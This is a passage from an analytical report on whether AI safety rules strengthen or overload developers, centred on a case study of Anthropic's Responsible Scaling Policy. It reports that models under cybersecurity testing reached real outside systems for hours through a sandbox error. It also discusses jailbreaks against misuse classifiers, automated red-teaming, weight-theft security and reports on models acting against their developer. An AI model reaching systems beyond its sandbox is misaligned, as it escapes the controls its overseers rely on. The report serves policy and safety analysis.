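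The researchers converted these changes into costs by estimating how companies combine data and computing, and found that one is a poor substitute for the other. The European companies behaved as if the law had raised the cost of data by 22 percent. Their total costs rose far less, because data is a small share of most companies' spending.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total variable production costs |
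|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The increase comes to about €18 billion a year across all EU companies in these industries. The cost of data rose less for larger companies, as one would expect if some compliance work is the same whatever a company's size.

By design, this study expresses every reaction to the law as an increase in the cost of data, so a company whose only privacy engineer had no time left would look the same as one that found storage a little too expensive. The figures also exclude one-off costs, effects on innovation, and multinationals, which are the companies most like frontier developers.

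Demirer and colleagues did not count the benefits of privacy. Their main result may include some of those benefits, since data that a company no longer keeps cannot leak. The 26 percent fall in storage probably reflects both reductions that lawmakers wanted and useful work that companies gave up, but the records don't show how much of each.

### AI models that reached Europe late

The closest evidence on AI developers comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation that compared when 375 language models from June 2018 to May 2026 became available in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom. According to the Croatian news site tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, at least 11 percent of the releases were late in the EU or never arrived, compared with 7 percent in the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rates, at 26 percent in the EU and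 15 percent in the United Kingdom. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU as a web app 71 days late.

GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 delays and omissions in its data mainly to regulation. (The 68 must combine the EU and British cases, because 11 percent of 375 is only about 41.) The main obstacle was data protection law, also the headline finding in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026). Models that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text-only models. The AI Act is too recent to have much affected these figures.

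A late release could indicate overload if the product was waiting for a few privacy lawyers to finish their work. It could also be a commercial decision to serve the largest market first, or an attempt to pressure regulators. Outsiders usually learn the reason from the company, which has an interest in blaming the law. If the company improved its handling of personal data during the delay, the law also had a benefit, but the published figures measure only the length of the delay.

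The difference between the EU and the United Kingdom is more informative, because their data protection laws are very similar. If the amount of work had caused the delays, they should have been about the same in both places. GovAI's researchers think that EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to training and releasing language models. At least part of the shortage of capacity may therefore have been among regulators, and even a developer with plenty of lawyers has to wait if the authority has too few to answer its question.

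### Official reasons for delay

The European Commission also missed the AI Act's 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing examples to help companies decide whether a system was "high-risk", according to Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026). Companies had to prepare for duties due that August without being sure which of their systems were covered.

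By then the Commission had proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The News International's *EU updates AI act, rules delay until 2027* gives the reason as allowing AI developers more time to comply. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* mentions growing pressure from businesses and lobby groups, and describes the proposal as an attempt to keep Europe competitive. These reasons may all be true, but none of them shows that companies were overloaded. More time is a good remedy for missing guidance and for the work of learning a rule. It does little for a company that would still have too few specialists in 2028, unless the company uses the time to train some.

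The postponement also created work. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, so a cautious company had probably already done much of its preparation. Lawmakers did not postpone every requirement. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* explains that since 2 August chatbot providers have had to tell people they are dealing with an AI, although providers of generative systems already on sale have until December to start marking their output in a form that software can detect.

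Other European bodies worried that simplification would go too far. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities opposed parts of a related proposal that would have narrowed the definition of personal data, and argued that easier compliance must not weaken fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the AI Act. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for stricter AI rules, so it also has a stake in the debate.

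A US executive order of December 2025 described the variety of state AI laws as a threat to American competitiveness and set up a task force to challenge some of them in court. The order is a political judgment about regulatory burden and contains no measurement of the burden. It also adds a risk that a developer will build up a compliance team for a state requirement that a court then strikes down.

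### What Anthropic told investors

A company gains by exaggerating its burdens when it lobbies against a rule, and by playing them down when it advertises to customers. In a share prospectus it has reason to list every risk it can think of, because investors may sue over one it left out. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 has 93 pages of risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length of the list is weak evidence of how heavy Anthropic's burdens are, since companies going public commonly disclose a great many risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

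The passage on regulation in Anthropic's S-1 is fairly routine. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns that AI laws are changing quickly in many jurisdictions, which makes it uncertain how it may develop and sell its models.

The passage that comes closest to describing overload is about Anthropic's own speed. Anthropic uses its models to help develop their successors, and it warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Demand would then exceed capacity because of Anthropic's core work rather than legislation. A mandate can make this worse by taking evaluators away from their tests to write reports, but it can also help if it gives them the authority to delay a release.

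Much less evidence exists about small AI developers. There seems to be no survey of them comparable to the one of German app developers, and the American state laws exempt most of them from the main duties.

### Rich companies with overloaded teams

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and about 5,300 employees three months later, or roughly $25 million per employee. Such a company can easily pay any fee or fine in the state laws and still have a five-person team that is months behind on its work.

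Growth makes it more likely that demands will exceed capacity. If a developer goes from four major models a year to eight and tests each the same way, its evaluators have twice as much work even though no law has changed. The extra models bring in money within months, but hiring and training evaluators takes longer.

Safety failures can also reduce a company's capacity for safety work. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes cybersecurity tests in which four models reached real computer systems outside Anthropic, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. These precautions were sensible, but they limited the company's testing just after it had learned that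 it needed to do more.

A wealthy developer can't use overload as an excuse indefinitely. It may be unable to find another biological-risk specialist by next month, but it decided last year how many to train, and over two years the size of its team is mostly its own choice. If lawmakers announce duties well in advance and then don't change them, developers can avoid much of the overload by paying for enough staff in time. Illinois partly did this by starting its audits a year after its other duties.

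Money helps less when every developer needs the same specialists at once, because hiring them from another company doesn't increase the total number available. A developer may also recruit from an outside evaluator or a government agency, which usually can't match a frontier developer's salaries. This would relieve the developer's own team but weaken an organisation that is supposed to check its work.

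## Anthropic's safety policy from 2023 to 2026 as a test case

A single policy can strengthen one part of a company's work and distort another. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026 after concluding that some of the policy's promises were doing harm. The company publicly logs each change, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

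Much of what outsiders know about the policy's effects inside Anthropic comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. He is partly criticising his own earlier work, which makes his criticism more believable. But he was also defending a decision he had pressed for, at the company that employs him, and outsiders can't check most of what he describes.

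### If-then commitments

The policy consisted of if-then commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the rewrite. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), a name inspired by the biosafety levels of American laboratories.

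According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a model at level 2 might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search would. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Level 3 had a deployment standard to guard against misuse by customers and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need those levels.

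Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The company hoped that this commitment would press its own staff to get safeguards ready and that rivals would copy it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported in 2024 that Amodei also hoped the policy would eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its introduction.

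The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it through the policy's versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was unconditional.

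In February 2025 the policy delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by almost a week. Safety staff had warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon, so he held it back for extra tests, which showed it was less capable than staff had feared. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He called the decision painful, Infobae reports. The delay was short, but a different test result would have required level 3 safeguards that Anthropic was still preparing.

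### Testing too often to test well

The policy originally required a full round of tests at least every three months. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year, it found that the latest round was three days late and that some tests left out basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in steps or make several attempts. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) says that the three extra days improved the tests and judges that these lapses posed minimal risk.

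Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, extended the interval between evaluations to six months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It had also left evaluators too little time to improve their methods.

Anthropic's three-month testing rule is one of the few documented cases of a safety rule overloading a frontier developer's evaluators. Anthropic set the rule itself, and it displaced better safety testing rather than product work. Judged by the number of completed tests, the rule would have seemed stricter than the longer interval that replaced it.

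### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. To meet the deployment standard, it had developed classifiers, which are AI systems that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers had worked on the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy.

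Besides inventing a classifier, Anthropic needed engineers to build it into the product without making the product slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that companies reselling Claude used the same protection. These people had different managers and priorities. According to Karnofsky, the policy gave them a common goal that the company's leaders had publicly backed. It also put one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in touch with all of them.

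Anthropic benefited even from the paperwork. It wrote a report to show its board and the public that it met the deployment standard, and Karnofsky found that gathering the information in one place revealed the weakest points. The report also influenced later decisions, because the people making them expected to have to defend them. When someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

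Karnofsky is unsure whether this protection was worth all the effort. It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Anthropic treats similar classifiers at some other companies as evidence that its example spread, but they could equally be evidence that a careful developer would have built them by 2025 anyway.

The size of the risk is uncertain too. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

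### Security against theft

The level 3 security standard had more mixed results. Karnofsky credits it with prompting a company-wide effort that expanded Anthropic's security work. But much of that effort went into a few measures against the theft of model weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

A limit on transfer speed works because model weights are very large files. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes over a connection that carries a gigabyte a second. At a megabyte a second, copying would take more than 11 days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing.

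Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable investment but worries that they drew effort away from ordinary security, which consists of many small, unexciting fixes. An attacker needs only one weak point, and most weak points are not specific to model weights.

Mathur reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number shows how much ordinary security work there was to do, but not that the policy had caused anyone to neglect it. Amodei described the number as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, presumably including at companies without such a policy.

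Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a skilled engineer with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic could probably have met without the limits on data transfer.

Anthropic settled the question with version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated the safeguards. The company said that these insiders added little to the risk. It argued, for example, that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to get help through a jailbreak that worked for everyone than through stolen weights. That may be correct, but Anthropic can expect people to doubt the explanation, because it found its hardest requirement unnecessary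 just as that requirement fell due.

### Levels that seemed out of reach

Anthropic had not written levels 4 and 5 in detail, but people generally took them to require protection against state-backed attackers. RAND, an American research organisation, describes its own highest security level, meant to stop the most capable of these attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would reach the corresponding abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then unless the company paused development, potentially for years, or let very few people use its models.

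The urgency that had driven the level 3 work disappeared. As Karnofsky describes it, staff could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

The requirements also affect how a company interprets the tests that would trigger them. Suppose a company believes that ignoring a real danger would cost it 200 units, and its tests suggest a 30 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. Declaring the model dangerous then avoids an expected loss of 60. The company will make the declaration if it means installing a filter that costs 10. If it means a pause that costs 100, the company will look for reasons to think the model is safe, so the same evidence can lead to a different conclusion without anyone lying.

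Karnofsky says he felt this pressure but doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. An employee's admission that commercial consequences weighed on risk assessments deserves to be taken seriously, but it also supported the rewrite he wanted, so it was not entirely against his interest.

In the one close call on the public record, Anthropic announced on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

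Anthropic had little reason to deny that the model had crossed the threshold, although the timing looks bad. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Karnofsky felt the pressure mainly at two higher thresholds, where the policy could have required a pause.

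### Ambitious, achievable and beneficial

Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning that it would still be worth the effort if circumstances changed. The policy's original targets were based instead on what it would take to keep the risk low. The table applies Karnofsky's criterion to the policy's main targets.

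| Target | Ambitious? | Achievable in time? | Clearly the best use of effort? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 deployment | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | Uncertain | Stronger safeguards and better coordination |
| Level 3 security, including expert insiders | Yes | No | Uncertain | Confusion about the aim |
| Level 3 security, without them | Not very | Yes | Uncertain | More security staff and tools, perhaps aimed too narrowly |
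| Levels 4 and 5 | Yes | Not without a long pause | No, in Karnofsky's view, for one company acting alone | Stalled planning and pressure on risk judgments |

The criterion fits these cases, but Karnofsky derived it from them, so they can't also be used to test it. None of the targets, not even the most successful, met the criterion's requirement of being clearly the best use of effort. That requirement may be too demanding, since few companies can know in advance which of several safety projects will matter most.

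Whether a standard is achievable also depends on what a company is willing to give up. Under the original policy, if Anthropic couldn't meet a standard in time, it would stop until it could. A standard looks unachievable only after someone has ruled out stopping. Karnofsky ruled it out openly. He thought that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

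Anthropic's later conduct complicates this argument. In November 2026 it delayed a training run by six weeks, and WPXI reports that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic could therefore pause on its own, at least for weeks, but Karnofsky had been considering a pause of years, which would be a far greater sacrifice.

### What version 3.0 changed

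Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its level 3 safeguards as its own commitment. It made protection of model weights against state-backed attackers a recommendation and dropped its general promise to pause.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins with weaker requirements and will adopt stricter ones if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

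Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all the competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic argues that stopping alone would make the world less safe.

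Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which assesses the overall risk from its models and gives the reasons for continuing. These reports also cover some models that only staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes. It includes Claude's review of the analysis and a section on how the analysis could be wrong.

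Separating the assessment from its consequences should make it easier to be honest. In the earlier example, the company could report a 30 percent chance of danger without triggering a pause, but it could then carry on as before. If the company justifies continuing partly by the risks that other developers already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when a model can automate research on the scale described above and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

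Four smaller revisions followed, and by July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. One lets the Trust demand an outside review and veto reviewers. Another cut the guaranteed readership of the full Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the material had become too sensitive. Anthropic also allowed reports to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so staff don't have to add last-minute changes.

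The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably at least partly because of automation, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. For example, if the industry would normally make models nine times more powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing and better methods, doubling the speed would make them 81 times more powerful in the same period.

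People who agree about the data could still disagree about whether a model has crossed the policy's threshold. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed much of the increase to AI, which suggests a crossing, but the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. The policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and compares them with a period before AI contributed much to research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. The activated part may concern this threshold, since the same article covers criticism of the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

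### The roadmap's record

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. The company does not promise to stop anything if it misses a goal, though it says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them. The table combines Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) with the list of current goals from Anthropic (2026).

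| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no new public goal followed |
| Begin ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" with little work on physical security |
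| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Completed by 8 July |
| Keep Claude in line with its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired; partly achieved |
| Automated attacks on Anthropic's own classifiers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigations of misuse | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central monitoring of AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
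| Broad improvements in ordinary security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with new goals added |

The automated attacks are the best result. Anthropic took eight questions from a public contest for finding jailbreaks and tried them against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. It took a day or two, whereas the contest had taken weeks or months. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, but the measure was clear and the company met the goal almost three months early.

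Because the security project's deadline was a flexible goal, Anthropic could postpone it. The company wanted the same people to work first on ordinary security, which Karnofsky feared the old policy had neglected, and by then it also doubted that isolated networks would be practical within a year or two. A fixed commitment would have kept those people on the less useful project.

It is harder to say whether retiring the goal was a sensible decision or a missed target. Under this goal, Anthropic checked samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. The checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped doing them routinely. Companies rarely remove a safety procedure, and removing this one may have been justified. But the procedure aimed to find only problems that Claude could detect, so finding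 no new ones is weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic also admits that it tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it retired the goal 18 days after the deadline.

Eight months is too short to show whether public goals with no fixed consequence put as much pressure on a company as the old promise did. Anthropic has met, or nearly met, most of the deadlines that have passed. It has also changed some goals, which is much easier when a company grades its own progress.

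### Broken promises

Critics explain the rewrite more simply, saying that Anthropic found its promises inconvenient and dropped them. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on these promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but thinks it should still face the consequences.

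In a companion piece two days later, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, so its value depends on how much people trust the company. Mowshowitz also pointed out that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

Williams and Freund share some of these worries. The old promise made it embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, whereas a Risk Report in which the company admits to a high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract much less attention. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic could have made other firm promises with fairly little sacrifice, such as a minimum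 number of staff for its safety goals.

Their first reaction to the new policy was negative, but they came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the promise and then used the exception in the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk, even if that was untrue. They preferred an open change of policy to a promise that the company would not keep.

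That defends the honesty of the change more than its content. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company, and at that point any company can find reasons why the promise was a mistake. Karnofsky's reasons are better than most. He says he began arguing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened and before Anthropic activated level 3. RAND's statement about the highest security level comes from outside the company, and the earlier problem with three-month testing shows that a strict rule can make safety work worse.

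Anthropic could instead have kept its promise to pause but replaced the vague standards for levels 4 and 5 with ones it could meet. Karnofsky's view that pausing alone would be a mistake explains why it did not, and is his central disagreement with the critics. The distortions he describes are good evidence that the old targets were badly chosen, but weaker evidence that a company should never commit to pausing.

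### What a voluntary policy can show about law

Anthropic's experience with level 3 is useful to lawmakers because it shows that a developer can run strong misuse safeguards at what the company calls a reasonable cost. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what companies already do than something nobody has tried. A voluntary policy can therefore make a later law easier to pass, even if the policy itself doesn't bind anyone.

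The case is less informative about levels 4 and 5. A law that bound every developer would ease Anthropic's worry about rivals, at least within the countries that enforced it, but it could not make RAND's highest security level achievable. If lawmakers required that level anyway, every developer would have to stop building the models it applied to, and lawmakers would need to defend the rule as a limit on development rather than as a security standard.

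Under a law, a developer would still have an incentive to judge its model less capable, and possibly a stronger one, because it would risk a penalty as well as a delay. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to decide whether a model has crossed a legal threshold. A law would also take longer to correct than a company policy. Anthropic took about a year to replace its three-month testing rule and published nine versions of its policy in under three years. Few legislatures could revise a law that quickly, though the freedom to revise its own policy also let Anthropic drop its promise to pause.

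Even when a law holds a developer to its own framework, the developer can still revise that framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, so regulators may be unable to fine it for missing the roadmap's more ambitious goals.

Williams and Freund argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. The proposal resembles the if-then promise that Anthropic had removed from its own policy nine months earlier, but it would also apply to Anthropic's rivals.

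## How to tell strengthening from overload

Anthropic's old rule that it test its models every three months was making the tests worse, though it looked strict from outside. Outsiders found out only because the company explained the problem when it changed the rule. To recognise such a case sooner, an observer has to look separately at a mandate's effects on safety and on core work (here, developing and releasing models, but not safety research).

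| | Core output rises | Core output falls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety improves | Strengthening, as when better test records also speed up research | Intended restraint, a price worth paying, or overload in the product teams |
| Safety gets worse | Overload in the safety teams alone, or paperwork that has replaced real checks | Overload across the company |

A mandate that produces only a document may leave safety and output unchanged, so it fits none of the four cells.

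Slower output alone doesn't show which case applies, because it appears in both cells on the right. A shortage of chips or the loss of a few good engineers can also cause it. Faster output doesn't rule out overload either. A company that ran 1,000 experiments last year and 1,500 this year is still losing work to a mandate if it would have run 2,000 without it. The relevant comparison is always with output without the mandate, which nobody can observe directly.

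Safety is even harder to measure, since nobody can count the catastrophes a rule prevented. An observer needs indirect measures, such as the share of planted faults that a company's tests catch, or the time staff take to shut down a misbehaving system.

### Seven questions to ask

No single measurement separates these cases, but several together can make one explanation much more likely than the others.

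| Question | Answer that suggests strengthening | Answer that suggests overload or empty paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the slowdown? | Yes, and they said so beforehand | No, work is waiting for busy people |
| Do required assessments change decisions? | Sometimes | Never, or they arrive too late |
| Whose hours does the mandate use? | Those of people with time to spare | Those of a few specialists |
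| How are waiting times moving? | They are steady | They are growing, especially for other work |
| What would the company lose if the activity stopped? | A check that nothing else provides | Only the record |
| Can staff report bad results freely? | Yes, and managers hear of them quickly | Staff keep quiet or avoid writing things down |
| Do costs fall with practice? | Yes, and quality holds up | No, or only because staff copy old text |

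The best evidence of whether a delay was intended is what lawmakers or managers wrote before it began. Explanations written afterwards are less reliable, because a company whose reviewers have fallen behind can call the delay caution. An intended delay can also hide an unintended one. If a law requires a 90-day wait and the company's own review during that time grows from 30 days to 80, the release date doesn't change, so outsiders don't notice the slowdown.

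To find out whether assessments change decisions, managers would have to record what they plan to do before they see each result. Suppose a company runs 50 assessments a year, each taking 60 hours of specialists' time, and one of them leads it to hold back a model. The company spent 3,000 hours on assessments to change one decision, which is worthwhile if the model was dangerous. But the number of changed decisions can understate or overstate how useful assessments are. Researchers who expect an assessment may fix faults in advance, so a useful assessment may not change any decision once the results are in. A team that wants to look influential can recommend small changes that its colleagues were going to make anyway.

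Measuring waiting times requires the dates when requests arrived and when staff finished them. The best requests to measure are those the mandate doesn't cover, because work with a legal deadline tends to delay other work. Several quarters of data are more useful than one bad month, since a team near full capacity can fall behind gradually. An observer should also count the requests, because waits can shorten only because researchers have stopped proposing experiments that need a slow review.

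A new duty should take less time as staff learn it. An observer can check this by comparing the hours spent on the same report each quarter, but the hours also fall when someone refiles last quarter's report with a new date. Rising hours are ambiguous too, because newer models may be harder to assess.

Illinois's anonymous reporting process will produce some evidence on whether staff can report bad results. Employees can also call the state attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, whereas New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The number of reports is a poor measure because it rises both when a company has more problems and when its staff trust the process more. A better measure is how long a bad result takes to get from the person who found it to someone who can stop a release. An auditor could trace a few results through the company's messages,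 though researchers who feared this might put less in writing.

To judge what a company would lose by stopping an activity, an observer can list every purpose the activity might serve and look for evidence of each. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022) did this for "Take 5" cards, which resemble the hazard cards at the mining site that Provan described. It identified five possible benefits: improving the plan for the task, making workers more alert, teaching them about hazards, giving managers data, and proving that the company had taken care. The method depends on a complete list, and people can easily forget a purpose that matters only once in ten years.

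### The 5,000-hour example

Suppose a new mandate takes 5,000 hours of work a year at a developer with 500 technical staff, each of whom works 1,800 hours. That is about 0.6 percent of their combined 900,000 hours. But if the work requires judging dangerous-capability tests, and only 25 of the staff can do that, it takes 5,000 of those 25 people's 45,000 hours, or 11 percent. Both percentages are correct, so the company could cite the higher one to argue that it is overloaded, and its critics could cite the lower one to argue that it isn't.

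Whether 11 percent is too much depends on how busy the specialists already are. If they spend 92 percent of their time on existing work, they have 3,600 hours free, which is 1,400 fewer than the mandate requires. At 200 hours a test, the company would have to drop seven tests a year.

One more trained specialist would add 1,800 hours, enough to cover the work, but the team would then be busy 99 percent of the time, and small surprises would cause very long waits. Getting back to 92 percent would take three new specialists instead of one. If lawyers and technical writers could do 4,000 of the 5,000 hours, the original 25 specialists would be busy 94 percent of the time and could manage without new colleagues. An observer should therefore ask which parts of a duty only specialists can do before concluding that the duty is too heavy.

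Staff often have to estimate these hours from memory. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, a study of a German bakery chain, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) asked shop staff how long they spent on checklists. Store managers reported more than eight hours a week and other workers more than five, but the researchers allowed that both figures might be exaggerated. Watching people work helps to correct this. Zegers, Veenstra and colleagues (2020) included observation in *Perceived Burden Due to Registrations for Quality Monitoring and Improvement in Hospitals*, their study of the records that hospital staff keep about the quality of care. At an AI developer, calendars and computer logs could provide a further check, although they would miss the time needed to return to an experiment after an interruption.

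### Why complaints and praise are weak evidence

Rules often cost less than people expect. When American officials set a limit for hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers adapted and destroyed three cows. This example comes from *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), which compares forecast and actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules.

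The 1999 version of *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* counts a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it. Of the 25 rules it covers, the forecast of total cost was too high for 12, too low for two and accurate for five, and the other six could not be judged. The version published in 2000 covers 28 rules and has 14 overestimates and three underestimates.

These forecasts came from government agencies, so they test companies' complaints only indirectly, through the data that industry supplied. Harrington and colleagues also describe a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett that examined industry's own forecasts of spending on pollution equipment. Both the EPA and industry tended to overestimate this spending, industry by somewhat more. That supports some scepticism about companies' complaints, although the study relied on totals for whole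 sectors, which are hard to interpret.

However, the total costs of EPA and OSHA rules were lower than expected partly because the rules achieved less than expected, so the results don't show that rules are cheap. After OSHA set a standard for coke ovens in 1976, for instance, industry spent far less than forecast, mainly because many companies did not fully comply. Forecasts of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Similarly, an AI developer that spends little on a safety law may have complied efficiently, or may not be complying.

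Industry complaints about a rule's cost can also look false because they succeeded in delaying the rule. During a delay of several years, engineers may find a cheaper way to comply, even though the original cost forecast would have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once.

Even a forecaster with no bias could overestimate most of the time. Suppose nine rules each cost $70 million and a tenth costs $370 million. A forecast of $100 million for every rule would be right on average but too high for nine of the ten. In *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023) looked for more specific causes in 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Forecasters most often went wrong by misjudging what companies would have done without the rule or by underestimating new technology.

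The main weakness of these comparisons for judging overload is that they omit some costs. Harrington and colleagues list shifted management focus, disrupted production and discouraged investment among the costs that official forecasts ignore. Estimates of these hidden costs vary widely. Harrington and colleagues cite one study of the steel industry in which a dollar of reported spending on pollution control came with as much as $12 of total cost, and another of 11 industries in which it came with only 80 cents, because companies saved money elsewhere. A developer that complains about lost attention may be right, and the record of past forecasts can't show whether it is.

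Forecasts from language models have not settled how much compliance costs either. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* reports that language models predicted much higher compliance costs than official sources did, and takes this as a sign that officials underestimate them. But this only compares one set of forecasts with another, and the models may have been trained on the same industry complaints that the officials had discounted.

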